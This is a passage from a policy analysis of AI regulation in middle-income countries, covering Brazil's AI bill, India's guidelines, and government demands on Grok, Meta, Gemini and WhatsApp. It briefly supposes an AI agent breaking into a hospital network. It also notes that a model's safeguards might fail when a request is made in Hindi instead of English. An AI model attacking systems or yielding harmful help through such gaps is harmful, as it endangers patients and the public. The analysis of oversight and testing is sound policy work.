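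| | Binding provisions | Areas covered, out of four | Main documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 18 | 4 | Court, election and criminal rules; a general AI bill |
| India | 1 | 4 | Guidelines; rules for online platforms |
| Kenya | 0 | 4 | A strategy, a code of practice and a bill |
| Nigeria | 0 | 2 | One bill |
| Peru | A few | 1 | A criminal statute |
| South Africa | 0 | 0 | None |

The four areas are risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting. National income explains little about which countries have binding law on general-purpose AI. Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa have none, but neither do Japan, Israel, Switzerland or Chile, and France and Germany have only the EU's.

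A more important division is between the model layer (the trained model itself) and the application layer (products and uses built on it). Only the EU and South Korea attach duties to a property of the model. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, while South Korea sets its threshold at 10^26 and adds two other conditions. Everywhere else, duties depend on who uses a system and for what. Of the 127 prohibitions in the study, 90 ban a use and only 24 ban an ability. A regulator can test for a dangerous ability before release, but it can enforce a ban on a use only after somebody has broken it. Middle powers are therefore already governing deployment, much as Anton Leicht recommends.

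The study takes its categories from the EU's AI Act, the OECD and the G7, and Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly why the EU scores best. The study counts a document only if it singles out general-purpose AI or its risks, which excludes laws on AI in general. Peru passed a general AI law in 2023 and issued detailed regulations under it in 2025, but the study counts only a criminal statute for Peru. It also omits two binding Brazilian rules described in the law firm TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). The federal medical council bars AI systems from giving patients a diagnosis directly, and the telecoms regulator requires operators that use AI to follow eight principles, including transparency and non-discrimination.

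The study also leaves out rules about who profits from AI, such as payment to authors whose work trains a model, one of the most contested issues in Brazil's AI debate. A rule's legal form can also be a poor guide to its effect. A Chilean expert told Schwab and colleagues that chatbots on commercial websites there now identify themselves as AI because the consumer agency recommended it.

### Brazil's bill

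Brazil's general AI bill, PL 2338/2023, grew out of a year's work by a committee of jurists. The best account of the text that reached the Senate floor is by Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*. Their organization, Data Privacy Brasil, helped draft the bill and campaigned for it, so they are well informed but not neutral. The bill would work as follows:

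1. **Classification.** Before a system goes on the market, the company that develops, distributes or uses it may assess its risk. A coalition of civil-society groups, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025), wants this step to be compulsory. It argues that this would not slow innovation, because the bill already exempts research and testing before release.
2. **Bans.** Nobody may develop or use AI for autonomous weapons, for predicting crimes from someone's personality, or for state scoring of citizens. Real-time facial recognition in public is illegal except in certain police and court cases.
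3. **High-risk uses.** These include hiring, school admissions, medical diagnosis and access to public benefits. Companies must assess the effect on people's rights before release and publish their conclusions. Anyone affected can demand an explanation and a review by a human.
4. **Everything else.** Companies must tell people that they are dealing with AI, protect their data and avoid discrimination.

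*Privacidade em Pauta* (2025), a guide for businesses from FIEMG, the industry federation of Minas Gerais state, notes that the right to human review would not apply to systems below the high-risk tier. Data protection law partly fills this gap, since it already lets Brazilians request a review of fully automated decisions that use their personal data.

The bill covers frontier models in less detail. Its definition of general-purpose AI resembles the EU's, but its definition of systemic risk differs. As quoted in *Contribuições ao PL 2338/2023* (Batista, 2025), systemic risk covers possible harm from general-purpose and generative AI with a significant impact on fundamental rights. This definition could include a model that helped someone build a biological weapon, but it gives the regulator no threshold for deciding in advance which models to watch.

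According to Zanatta and Rielli, an earlier version of Brazil's AI bill would have required developers of generative AI to identify and reduce foreseeable risks before selling it, including risks to the environment and to reliable information. The Senate committee removed that clause in December 2024, but Schwab and colleagues still count the bill among the few outside the EU that would make developers assess risks and report incidents.

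PL 2338 goes further than the EU's AI Act on copyright. The Act makes developers publish a summary of their training data and respect authors' decisions to opt out. The bill has similar duties, but it would also make companies pay for the protected works they train on and let authors negotiate as a group. These payments would probably cost foreign developers more than anything else in the bill, though developers could argue that Brazilian copyright law doesn't apply to copying done on servers outside Brazil.

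Existing agencies would enforce Brazil's rules. Senators dropped a plan for a central AI authority, partly because businesses feared a powerful new agency. They chose the data protection agency, ANPD, to coordinate the regulators of health, telecoms, banking and other sectors. The EU instead set up an AI Office to supervise general-purpose models.

### Who fought over it, and why it stalled

The National Confederation of Industry (CNI), Google and Meta resisted the bill, and an earlier committee vote failed because of lobbying by technology companies and the CNI and opposition from the right, according to Brasil de Fato, a Brazilian news site. The senator in charge of the text, Eduardo Gomes, then removed rules on mass layoffs and on workers' participation in impact assessments, as the CNI had asked, and, Brasil de Fato reported, cut two clauses on the integrity of information at the opposition's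 request. But he rejected amendments that would have deleted the copyright rules, which musicians and actors such as Caetano Veloso and Fernanda Torres had defended in an open letter. By the time of the committee vote, Gomes could cite support from the banks' federation, São Paulo's industrialists and civil-society groups.

This only loosely fits the third prediction, that domestic groups which gain from dependence defend it. Rules on layoffs would apply equally to companies that use Brazilian models, so the CNI was not defending foreign suppliers when it opposed those rules. In the Senate, the artists won a binding duty on foreign developers, but this doesn't count against the prediction because artists gain little from dependence on foreign AI.

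Brazil's Senate passed the AI bill on 10 December 2024. TozziniFreire calls the vote unanimous, but Congresso em Foco, a political news site, reports that there was no roll call and that three senators spoke against the bill. The text went to the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, in March 2025, according to the Senate's record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023).

The bill has been in the Chamber ever since. In December 2025 civil-society groups were still asking the Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, to publish his version, according to Transparência Brasil's *Open letter* (2025). The Chamber planned a vote for 27 May 2026 but did not hold it. On 9 June its president, Hugo Motta, said that Ribeiro's report was unfinished and that he first needed to talk to the Senate, according to Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*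 (2026). In July the leaders postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

The elections have affected the bill's timetable more clearly than its content. The bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November (Caldero, 2026, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*). Two weeks later, deputies were negotiating a different technology bill, which would give the competition authority more power over large platforms (Vilanova, 2026, *Votação do PL das big techs deverá ficar para a próxima semana*). A new Congress takes office in February 2027. Under the Chamber's rules, a bill from the Senate survives the change, but if the deputies amend it, it goes back to a Senate in which two-thirds of the seats were also up for election.

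In June a Chamber committee also approved a narrower, separate bill on AI consumers' rights that would require transparency and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026).

Meanwhile, Brazil's courts have made their own rules. Resolution 615 of the National Council of Justice, which administers the judiciary, has applied to AI in the courts since 2025. It requires audits of impact assessments, and it is the only binding document from a middle-income country in Schwab's sample that defines a form of general-purpose AI. In 2026 the electoral court issued Resolution 23.755, which places duties on whoever distributes synthetic campaign material. Neither resolution applies to the company that trained the model.

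### India's choice not to legislate

India's IT ministry published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025 and concluded that the country did not need a separate AI law for now because existing laws covered most of the risks. The guidelines recommend that a human approve any critical action an AI system takes on its own and that systems be tested for whether people can stop or override them, but companies can ignore both recommendations without penalty. The only other jurisdiction in Schwab's sample that mentions such testing is the Australian state of New South Wales.

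The only binding Indian provision in the study comes from the intermediary rules, which the government amended in February 2026. Online platforms in India are not liable for what their users post as long as they follow these rules, a protection known as safe harbour. The amendment requires platforms to label realistic AI-generated images, audio and video, and gives them three hours instead of 36 to remove illegal material after an official order. The final text dropped a draft requirement that labels cover at least 10% of an image. The rules also require services that generate such material to take technical measures against illegal uses, which is the closest binding Indian law comes to imposing a duty on model developers.

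Financial regulators could go further, because banks depend on them for licenses. For this reason, financial guidance in Schwab's sample carries more practical force than most soft law. But India's main document in this area, the 2025 FREE-AI report, came from a committee that advises the central bank. It recommends adversarial testing and independent audits, which banks would have to carry out only if the central bank adopted the recommendations.

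India's approach is defensible for a government that wants investment and has a strong platform law. Its weakness is that safe harbour gives the government leverage over what appears on a platform but very little over how a model advises someone in a private conversation.

### Indonesia and Viet Nam

Schwab's sample does not include Indonesia, and its only Southeast Asian country is Singapore. Indonesia has relied mainly on soft law for AI itself. A ministerial circular of December 2023 set out ethical principles, and in August 2025 Komdigi, the digital ministry, opened a consultation on a national AI roadmap. The government planned two presidential regulations, one for the roadmap and one for AI ethics. Presidential regulations can direct ministries and bind companies, but only a statute or a regional law can create criminal penalties in Indonesia.

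Komdigi's real power comes from an older rule on online services, Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020. It requires private platforms, including foreign ones, to register with the ministry and to remove prohibited content within 24 hours, or four in urgent cases. The ministry can block platforms that do not comply. In July 2022 it briefly blocked PayPal, Yahoo and the games store Steam because they had not registered. A chatbot company therefore faces a greater threat from this regulation than from the AI circular, but the regulation covers registration and content and has no provisions for testing models.

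Viet Nam's National Assembly passed a general AI law in December 2025, which took effect on 1 March 2026. The law closely follows the European approach in sorting systems into high, medium and low risk and requiring companies to show that high-risk systems meet set standards. Viet Nam is well ahead of Brazil in bringing a general law into force, which makes it hard to argue that middle-income countries cannot legislate on AI. But a one-party state can pass a law without the long public fight that Brazil has had, so Viet Nam's speed is little evidence of how well the law will work.

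### Bills and a withdrawn draft in Africa

Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, introduced in the Senate in February 2026, would require developers to assess the risks of their systems and would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers. Nigeria's bill on the digital economy would also require risk assessments, and a minister would report each year on companies' compliance. The Nigerian bill contains no prohibitions and no duty to report incidents. Both bills would have a regulator accredit AI auditors, an idea that comes from financial and standards regulation.

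Schwab and colleagues observe that countries with bigger AI industries prefer voluntary rules to strict bills like those of Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil. They leave open whether the size of the industry is the cause. A country with few AI companies has fewer firms to lobby against a strict bill, but drafting one also takes few resources. None of the three bills has passed, and Chile's similar bill has made little progress since 2024. South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026.

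### Who has to report an accident?

Schwab and colleagues argue that a duty to report serious incidents can be enforced only if it names an authority, defines the event that triggers a report, sets a deadline and attaches a consequence for not reporting. Half of the jurisdictions in their study have no reporting duty of their own. The table compares the main Brazilian and Indian rules with the EU's.

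| | Who reports | To whom | How fast | Penalty for not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: models with systemic risk | Developer | EU AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for companies that signed the EU's code of practice | Fines |
| EU: high-risk systems | Provider of the system | National authority or AI Office | Deadline depends on severity | Fines |
| Brazil: court rules | Courts | National Council of Justice | 72 hours | Orders to correct the problem |
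| Brazil: PL 2338, not passed | Developers and other suppliers | Regulator | Regulator to decide | The bill's general penalties |
| India: cyber incidents | Organization attacked | CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity team | 6 hours | None stated in the AI guidance |
| India: intermediary rules | Online platform | Relevant authority | No deadline | Loss of safe harbour |

Suppose an AI agent running on a foreign frontier model breaks into a hospital's network and shuts down its equipment. In the EU, the model's developer would have to tell the AI Office, which could then ask whether the same thing had happened elsewhere. In India, the hospital would have six hours to tell CERT-In, but the developer would not have to report anything. Brazil's AI rules would not require anyone to report it, although the hospital would have to notify ANPD if the attack put patients' personal data at serious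 risk.

India's deadline is by far the shortest. But the hospital knows only that somebody attacked it, and may never learn whether the model, the software around it or the person giving the orders was at fault. The developer is far better placed to find out. No rule in the study, including the EU's, requires anyone to combine reports about several models to find a failure they share.

India's guidelines also propose a national database of AI incidents, to which companies could report without threat of punishment. Schwab and colleagues found no other government that deliberately left out penalties. Aviation regulators in many countries similarly protect pilots who report their own mistakes. This approach works best when the people reporting have a stake in safety and a regulator already oversees them, but India has little oversight of foreign AI developers.

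### What they copied and what they wrote

The fifth prediction is that the periphery adopts more rules than it writes, and the bills support it. PL 2338 and Viet Nam's law both sort AI by risk as the EU does, and Brazil's bans on state scoring and real-time facial recognition closely resemble the European ones. But countries have borrowed selectively. Schwab and colleagues found that governments outside South Korea adopted the EU's category of high-risk uses, but none adopted by name its separate category for general-purpose models, the part of the European law that applies most directly to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

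A dependency theorist would expect this, since a government that needs those companies has reason not to confront them. A simpler explanation is that a regulator without the staff to examine a frontier model has little use for powers over one. Canada and Japan also have no binding duties on model developers, so a country need not be on the economic periphery to lack them.

The rules already in force are evidence against the prediction. Brazil's court and election resolutions, India's platform rules and Indonesia's registration system all extend domestic law that officials already knew how to enforce. Most of the borrowed texts in Brazil and Africa are still bills. Brazil's duty to pay authors for training data and India's penalty-free database both add to the European model, though neither is in operation.

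These countries have not yet written a rule that others copy, but the study would be unlikely to detect one. It records a link between two documents only when one names the other, and it measures every country against categories that came largely from Europe. A better test would check whether particular clauses, such as Brazil's payment rule, reappear in later bills elsewhere.

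## When has a government's demand made an AI company change its product?

Most middle-income countries have few binding rules for the companies that train models, but their governments can use older laws against a particular product. Five cases since 2022 involve data protection, online platforms, competition and consumer rights. In four of them, an AI company made changes, usually for one country and to the product built around the model.

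| Case | Demand | Legal power | How long it lasted | What changed, and where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, Indonesia and Malaysia | Stop sexual images of real people | Power to block online services | 22 days in Indonesia, nearly two weeks in Malaysia | Limits on image features, some worldwide and some by country |
| Meta's AI training, Brazil | Stop training on Brazilians' posts | Data protection law | 2 July to 30 August 2024 | Notices and an easier opt-out, in Brazil |
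| Gemini, India | Get permission before offering unreliable AI | Platform rules | Two weeks in March 2024 | Refusals on election questions, in India and other countries |
| Chatbots in WhatsApp, Brazil | Let rival chatbots in | Competition law | From 12 January 2026 | Access for a fee, in Brazil |
| Shop chatbots, Chile | Tell customers they are talking to AI | Consumer guidance, not binding | From 2022 | Labels on Chilean websites |

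### Grok

Around the start of 2026, people were using Grok, the xAI chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, to turn ordinary photos of women and children into sexual images. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia followed the next day. They were the first countries to do so, according to *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026). Malaysia's communications regulator had already sent X and xAI notices demanding better safeguards, and thought their replies relied too much on users to report abuse. The Jakarta Post (2026) reported that the regulator also appointed lawyers to start legal proceedings.

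On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, anywhere in the world. X would also stop Grok from generating new images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only in countries where such images are illegal. Malaysia lifted its block later that month. Indonesia lifted its own on 1 February, after X made a written commitment that included restricting access to certain features, according to Republic World (2026). The Indonesian ministry said it would keep checking and could suspend Grok again.

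The two blocks were only part of the reason for the worldwide change. Britain's online safety regulator and California's attorney general both opened investigations in the week X announced it. xAI also promised the Philippines that it would modify Grok for the local market with "total exclusion of pornographic content", according to The News, a Pakistani newspaper. So the company changed Grok for everybody in response to a complaint many governments shared, and offered a local version to a country that wanted more. The changes fell short of the promises, since Reuters journalists could still get sexualised images of real people from Grok in early February.

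### Meta's training data

In mid-2024 Meta changed its privacy policy to let it train generative AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. On 2 July Brazil's data protection agency, ANPD, ordered it to stop in Brazil or pay 50,000 reais a day. ANPD objected that Meta had explained the change poorly, made it hard to opt out and included children's posts without proper safeguards. Meta switched off its generative AI features in Brazil while the two sides negotiated. ANPD lifted the order on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify the opt-out form and exclude under-18s' accounts for the time being.

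This was the only one of the five demands that affected training. Meta trains its models for the whole world, so a rule about Brazilian posts very slightly changes a model that people use everywhere. But ANPD was protecting privacy, and a permanent ban could have made Meta's models reflect Brazil less, because they would have learned from less text written by Brazilians. Meta had paused the same plan in the European Union in June 2024, at the request of its Irish regulator, and did not resume it there for almost a year. Brazil's pause was much shorter.

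### Gemini and the Indian prime minister

In February 2024 a user asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that critics had accused him of policies that some experts considered fascist, but it was more guarded when asked the same about Donald Trump. A junior IT minister said the answer broke India's platform rules, and Google said it had worked quickly to fix the problem. On 1 March the ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get explicit government permission before offering AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. Start-ups and investors protested, and the minister said it was meant only for large platforms. On 15 March the ministry issued a new version that dropped the permission requirement but kept a labeling requirement.

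Google announced during those two weeks that it was restricting the election questions Gemini would answer in India. It did the same in other countries voting that year and had announced the plan in December 2023, before the question about Modi, so the advisory probably had little to do with it. Under the restriction, Gemini refused the questions and sent users to Google Search, but the restriction did not change how the model itself would describe any politician.

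A government can more easily get a company to make its model refuse a topic than to change what the model says about it, because the company can add a refusal with a filter. Refusals may suit ministers better than voters. When Gemini declined to discuss Modi, Indians who wanted a fair summary of the arguments about him were no better off.

### Chatbots in WhatsApp

In October 2025 WhatsApp, which Meta owns, announced terms that would bar general-purpose chatbots from its business service, while Meta's own assistant stayed in the app. New chatbot companies lost access at once and existing ones had until 15 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. Two of the existing companies, Luzia and Zapia, complained to Brazil's competition authority, CADE. They argued that WhatsApp had become the main way Brazilians reached their services, according to Commissioner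 Carlos Jacques's opinion on the case (CADE, 2026).

CADE ordered Meta on 12 January to suspend the terms while it investigated. Meta appealed, arguing that chatbots could overload its systems and that their makers could compete without WhatsApp. CADE's tribunal unanimously rejected the appeal on 4 March. Meta then told CADE it would charge $0.0625 for each message a chatbot sent, the same price as an advertising message. A user who got ten answers a day would cost the chatbot's maker about $19 a month, nearly as much as OpenAI charges Americans for its standard paid plan.

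In April CADE decided that the fee broke its order, because a high fee can exclude rivals as effectively as a ban. It kept a fine of 250,000 reais a day in force until Meta complied fully. The fine was roughly $50,000 a day, equal to the fee on 800,000 messages, so Meta could earn more from the fee than it lost to the fine if chatbot makers paid the fee and their products stayed popular.

Meta dealt with this dispute country by country. Italy's competition authority had suspended the same terms in December 2025, but only in Italy, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Meta exempted people with Italian phone numbers from them, and later those with Brazilian numbers. In June 2026, the European Commission ordered Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants, according to Jornal Económico's *Comissão Europeia obriga Meta a reabrir WhatsApp a assistentes de IA* (2026).

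The case counts somewhat against the second prediction, that local capacity grows on the center's terms, because CADE made Meta accept at least part of a condition it disliked. But Luzia is a Spanish product that runs on other companies' models. The order gave Brazilians a wider choice of assistants without affecting how the underlying models answer.

### Labels in Chile

Chile's consumer agency, SERNAC, published its interpretation of how consumer law applies to AI in 2022. It cannot fine shops for ignoring this guidance, but it can sue companies for breaking the consumer law itself. One expert told Schwab and colleagues that shops labeled their chatbots on SERNAC's advice. This account is the only evidence, but it is plausible because a label costs almost nothing. The shops and other businesses that use chatbots made the changes, and the developers of the models did not have to do anything.

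### The three costs

A company that receives a demand like these can build a local version, make the change worldwide or lose the market. It has reason to choose whichever costs least. The figures below, in millions of dollars, are invented.

| Local version | Worldwide change | Losing the market | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 300 | Builds a local version |
| 120 | 80 | 300 | Changes the model everywhere |
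| 20 | 80 | 10 | Leaves |
| 20 | 80 | 30 | Builds a local version |
| 20 | 80 | 900 | Builds a local version |

Making a separate version for one country is cheap when the company can do it with a filter, an instruction or a contract term. Meta needed only to check the country code of a phone number. It is expensive when the change has to go into the model's weights, because the company must then train, test and update two models. A worldwide change also annoys users in other countries who liked the product as it was. The cost of losing a market depends more on profit than on the number of users, so losing India would cost less than one might expect from its huge ChatGPT audience.

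A coalition raises only the third cost, that of leaving the market. In the third row, a country worth $10 million to the company cannot keep it from leaving, but three such countries making the same demand are worth $30 million, so the company builds a local version for them. A coalition thirty times larger, as in the last row, gets the same result because the local version still costs $20 million. To get a worldwide change, governments have to ask for something that a company cannot easily do in only one place. Separate demands might achieve more than a joint one. If five countries each required their own version, the company would pay $100 million for all five, so a single worldwide change that satisfied them all would be cheaper.

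The threat also has to be believable. A 5% chance of losing a $300 million market is an expected loss of $15 million, so a company might well ignore the threat rather than spend $20 million on a local version. Indonesia had blocked PayPal and Steam in 2022, and Brazil's Supreme Court had blocked X for more than a month in 2024, so X had good reason to take the threat of a block seriously. Small fines work less well, and Meta could afford to argue with CADE for months at $50,000 a day.

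### Can companies split compliance by country?

The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels Effect" for cases in which a large market's rules become worldwide practice because companies prefer one standard to several. Her conditions include a big market, a capable regulator and strict rules. The most important one here is that companies find it impractical or too costly to make separate versions. In the terms used above, the local version has to cost more than the worldwide change.

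Christoph (2026), whose argument Schwab and colleagues summarize, doubts that AI meets this condition. The EU's data protection law spread because companies had to rebuild the systems that store and process personal data, and then had no reason to keep weaker ones elsewhere. An AI company can sell the same trained model in every market and change only the paperwork, giving European customers full risk assessments and everyone else the legal minimum. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models because a duty to reduce their risks may eventually require changes to the model itself, but the EU would have to specify that duty early enough to affect training.

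Iradukunda (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. Iradukunda argues that the code's safety measures all apply to the model, and that customizing a model for each market would cost so much that signatories will follow the code worldwide.

The five cases support Christoph, but they are a poor test of Iradukunda's claim because none of them concerned catastrophic risks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are a better test. They share a single model but have different safeguards, so a developer can vary even its protections against cyberattacks without training a second model. This weakens Iradukunda's argument about cost. But once a company has tested a model for its ability to help build a biological weapon, the results apply everywhere, and so does any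 decision to delay its release. A duty to test before release is therefore more likely to spread than a duty to block particular answers.

It is also hard to know which changes the EU caused. Anthropic and OpenAI had published their own safety frameworks before the code existed, so they would have done some of what they do under it anyway.

For Brazil or Indonesia, the dispute matters because a local version of a product serves only some purposes. If Indonesia's government wants a chatbot to refuse pornography, a filter that works in Indonesia is enough. If it worries that someone abroad will use a model to attack Indonesian hospitals, a safer version for Indonesians does not help. Local versions are even less effective for open-weight models, because anyone can download the original from another country and remove the safeguards.

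### Is regulation from outside counterproductive?

Anton Leicht advises governing deployment partly because he thinks middle powers now harm themselves by trying to constrain frontier developers from outside. Schwab and colleagues set out his reasons. The EU has repeatedly delayed parts of its AI Act, and enforcing it against frontier developers is politically risky. The US government treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic matter, so international agreements will not bind it. Europe's earlier technology rules spread partly because few politicians elsewhere paid attention to them, but AI now gets plenty of attention. A government that regulates developers from outside therefore risks retaliation and gains little.

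One reply, from the practitioner Hodes (2026), accepts much of this but expects outsiders to influence developers by "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments become shared tests, common standards and customer expectations that work much like regulation. Schwab and colleagues likewise think middle powers cannot by themselves write treaties that restrain frontier developers, but can build the machinery such treaties would need. This role seems realistic, although it depends on others agreeing to the treaties.

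A second reply to Leicht is that X changed Grok worldwide within days of the first blocks. He could fairly answer that this was deployment, which he wants governments to regulate, and that several rich governments were also pressing X. The case fits better with an argument by Chatham House researchers, also summarized by Schwab and colleagues, that meaningful global coordination will be feasible only after a crisis that crosses borders. The Grok scandal was a small crisis of this kind, and governments made similar demands at the same time without a treaty.

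Leicht's advice rests on the assumption that rules on deployment are politically safer than rules on development, but the United States imposed a tariff on Brazil in 2026 partly because of court orders to social networks, which had nothing to do with developing AI.

### Pressure from Washington

The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) opened an investigation of Brazil in July 2025 under Section 301, the law it had used against Brazil's computer policy in 1985. In June 2026 USTR (2026) listed its digital complaints, which did not include AI rules. It said Brazilian courts had secretly ordered American social networks to remove political posts and suspend profiles, sometimes worldwide, and had fined companies that refused. It also said Brazil had favored its own electronic payment service over American ones. The Government of Brazil replied on 1 July in its *Comments on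 the Notice of Determination Concerning Action Pursuant to Section 301* (2026).

On 15 July USTR announced a 25% tariff on certain Brazilian goods. It took effect a week later with some exemptions, according to EY's *USTR issues Notice of Action imposing 25% Section 301 tariffs* (2026). The United States never carried out its threat in the 1980s, so Brazil is worse off this time. Talks resumed in late August, but *Brasília is not expecting much from upcoming talks with Washington* (Ribeiro, 2026) reported low Brazilian expectations. The investigation also covered ethanol, patents, corruption and deforestation, so nobody can say how much of the tariff Brazil would have avoided by changing its digital rules.

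Indonesia faced pressure earlier in the process, through a trade agreement. In July 2025, in return for a lower tariff, it promised the United States to give companies certainty that they could transfer personal data there and to support a permanent ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions. The two governments signed the full agreement on 19 February 2026. The next day, the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that had led Indonesia to negotiate. The agreement could not take effect until both sides completed their domestic legal procedures. Neither promise prevents Indonesia from blocking a chatbot again, but the promise on data makes it harder for Indonesia to require AI companies to keep Indonesians' data in the country, where its regulators could reach it.

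Brazil's digital markets bill has drawn a more specific objection. ISTOÉ's *EUA criticam lei digital brasileira* (2026) reports that twenty Republican members of Congress asked USTR in July to act against the bill as discriminatory. Officials in President Lula's office called this interference, according to Brasil de Fato's *Planalto vê ofensiva parlamentar dos EUA contra regulação de Big Techs* (2026). The lower house passed the bill anyway on 3 December, more than four months after the tariff began. American pressure has therefore not stopped Brazil from legislating so far, but the bill now goes to the Senate, which could still weaken or drop it.

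The bill would create a new department in CADE for the largest technology groups. Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara aprova projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais* explains how it would work:

1. A group comes into consideration if it earns more than 50 billion reais a year worldwide (roughly $10 billion) or at least 5 billion in Brazil.
2. The department examines whether the group controls access to a digital ecosystem, has substantial market power and makes other businesses depend on it.
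3. CADE's tribunal decides whether to designate the group, and can then impose special obligations on it.

Jornal de Brasília's *Câmara dos Deputados aprova regulação econômica das big techs* (2026) compares the bill to the EU's Digital Markets Act, which American technology companies also resist. Meta, Google and Microsoft would easily pass the revenue test, and OpenAI probably would too, but CADE would still have to show that other Brazilian businesses depend on OpenAI to reach their customers. Under the bill, CADE could have set terms for WhatsApp before Meta shut out the chatbots, but it could not change what a chatbot tells its users, because the bill covers only competition.

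## Can they test frontier models for themselves?

Governments that have got an AI company to change a product were usually reacting to something anyone could see, such as the sexual images Grok generated. Other faults appear only when somebody looks for them. A model might refuse to explain how to break into a power company's network when asked in English, but explain it when asked in Hindi. A government that can't find such faults has to trust the developer or rely on tests by other countries.

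### What a test requires

Testers need access to the model, people who can judge its answers, computing power and a set of test questions. Access determines most of what they can learn.

| Access | What testers can examine | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | The finished model, with its filters | Anyone with an account |
| Downloaded weights | The model itself, with safeguards removed if they wish | Anyone with enough chips, but only for open-weight models |
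| Early release | A new model before launch, sometimes with fewer safeguards | Mainly British and American government institutes and testers the developer picks |
| Internal | Training data, unreleased models, the company's own test results | The developer, and a few outsiders it invites |

Access before release matters most for safety because the developer can still fix or delay the model. The British and American institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in 2024. In October 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain had secured access to the latest generation of models for safety testing, according to webindia123's *Build machines that serve us* (2026).

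Computing power is rarely the obstacle to simple tests. Suppose an Indian university puts 2,000 prompts to a chatbot in English and four Indian languages, and each answer is about 500 tokens. The 10,000 answers come to 5 million tokens, which would cost $100 at an assumed price of $20 per million. But if two native speakers each spend three minutes on every answer, checking them takes 1,000 hours. Testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon or attack a network is much harder, because it takes specialists and usually a version of the model without its public safeguards.

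### India's institute

India's government announced an AI safety institute in January 2025. According to IndiaAI, which runs the national AI mission, a central hub assigns work to "cells" in universities, companies and research bodies. The institute is supposed to develop Indian tools, benchmarks and guidelines, train people, and prepare the country for future AI systems. Its published mandate does not mention testing foreign models before release.

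The institute's status is unclear, but it is probably still a program inside the IndiaAI Mission. IndiaAI describes it as established and invited partners to apply in mid-2025. But in October 2026 the mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, said the mission would add safety projects after the institute's "formal constitution" (Business Standard, *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*, 2026). That month an opinion article, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (Hindustan Times, 2026), warned that without one India would inherit other countries' definition of safety.

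India's AI mission allots its safety pillar 204.6 million rupees (about $2.5 million) over five years, according to *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a report to parliament by the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology. That is 0.2% of the mission's budget, compared with 44% for compute. The reported subsidy for Sarvam's chips was nearly five times the safety pillar's budget. Britain gave the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute £100 million in initial funding.

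The money has gone mainly to research projects. The Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office, reported that a second call for proposals drew more than 400 applications and that a committee chose five. Three detect deepfakes, one measures gender bias in models that advise farmers, and one builds a tool for attacking language models to find their weaknesses. With eight projects from an earlier round, the total is 13.

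Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, said at the same event as Shrivastava that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". This is too harsh. Two months earlier, the company Josh Talks and a research group at IIT Madras had launched Voice of India, a platform that tests AI in Indian languages and accents and covers safety, cultural fit and legal reasoning, according to Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026). But a platform like this can work with publicly available products, and so far it informs buyers rather than giving the government a say before products launch.

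India's dealings with Anthropic have been about using models, not examining them. It wants to join Project Glasswing to stress-test its own systems. The 60–70% figure from the IT ministry's S. Krishnan is the share of this work that existing models can do, not a measure of their capability, according to Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). By December Anthropic was working with CERT-In, India's cybersecurity team, on defense and planned an applied AI lab in India for early 2027, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic To Set Up Applied Frontier AI Lab in India* (2026). Indian engineers may learn a lot about the models this way. But an agency that depends on Anthropic's tools for its own defense will find it awkward to publish damaging tests of them, and Anthropic decides what to share. This fits the second prediction, that local capacity grows on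 the center's terms.

### Kenya in the network, Brazil and Indonesia outside it

Governments with safety institutes or similar offices formed an international network in 2024. The AI Security Institute (2026), Britain's testing body, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only middle-income country among them. Brazil, India and Indonesia are not members, though India hosted some of the network's discussions at its AI summit in February 2026.

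In December 2025 the group dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The American member belongs to NIST, the US standards agency, whose aims for its international work include reflecting "American values". Kenya can comment on the methods the network develops, but the richer members have most of the staff and all the early access to models. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) puts these institutes' average budget at $10 million, with a few dozen staff each.

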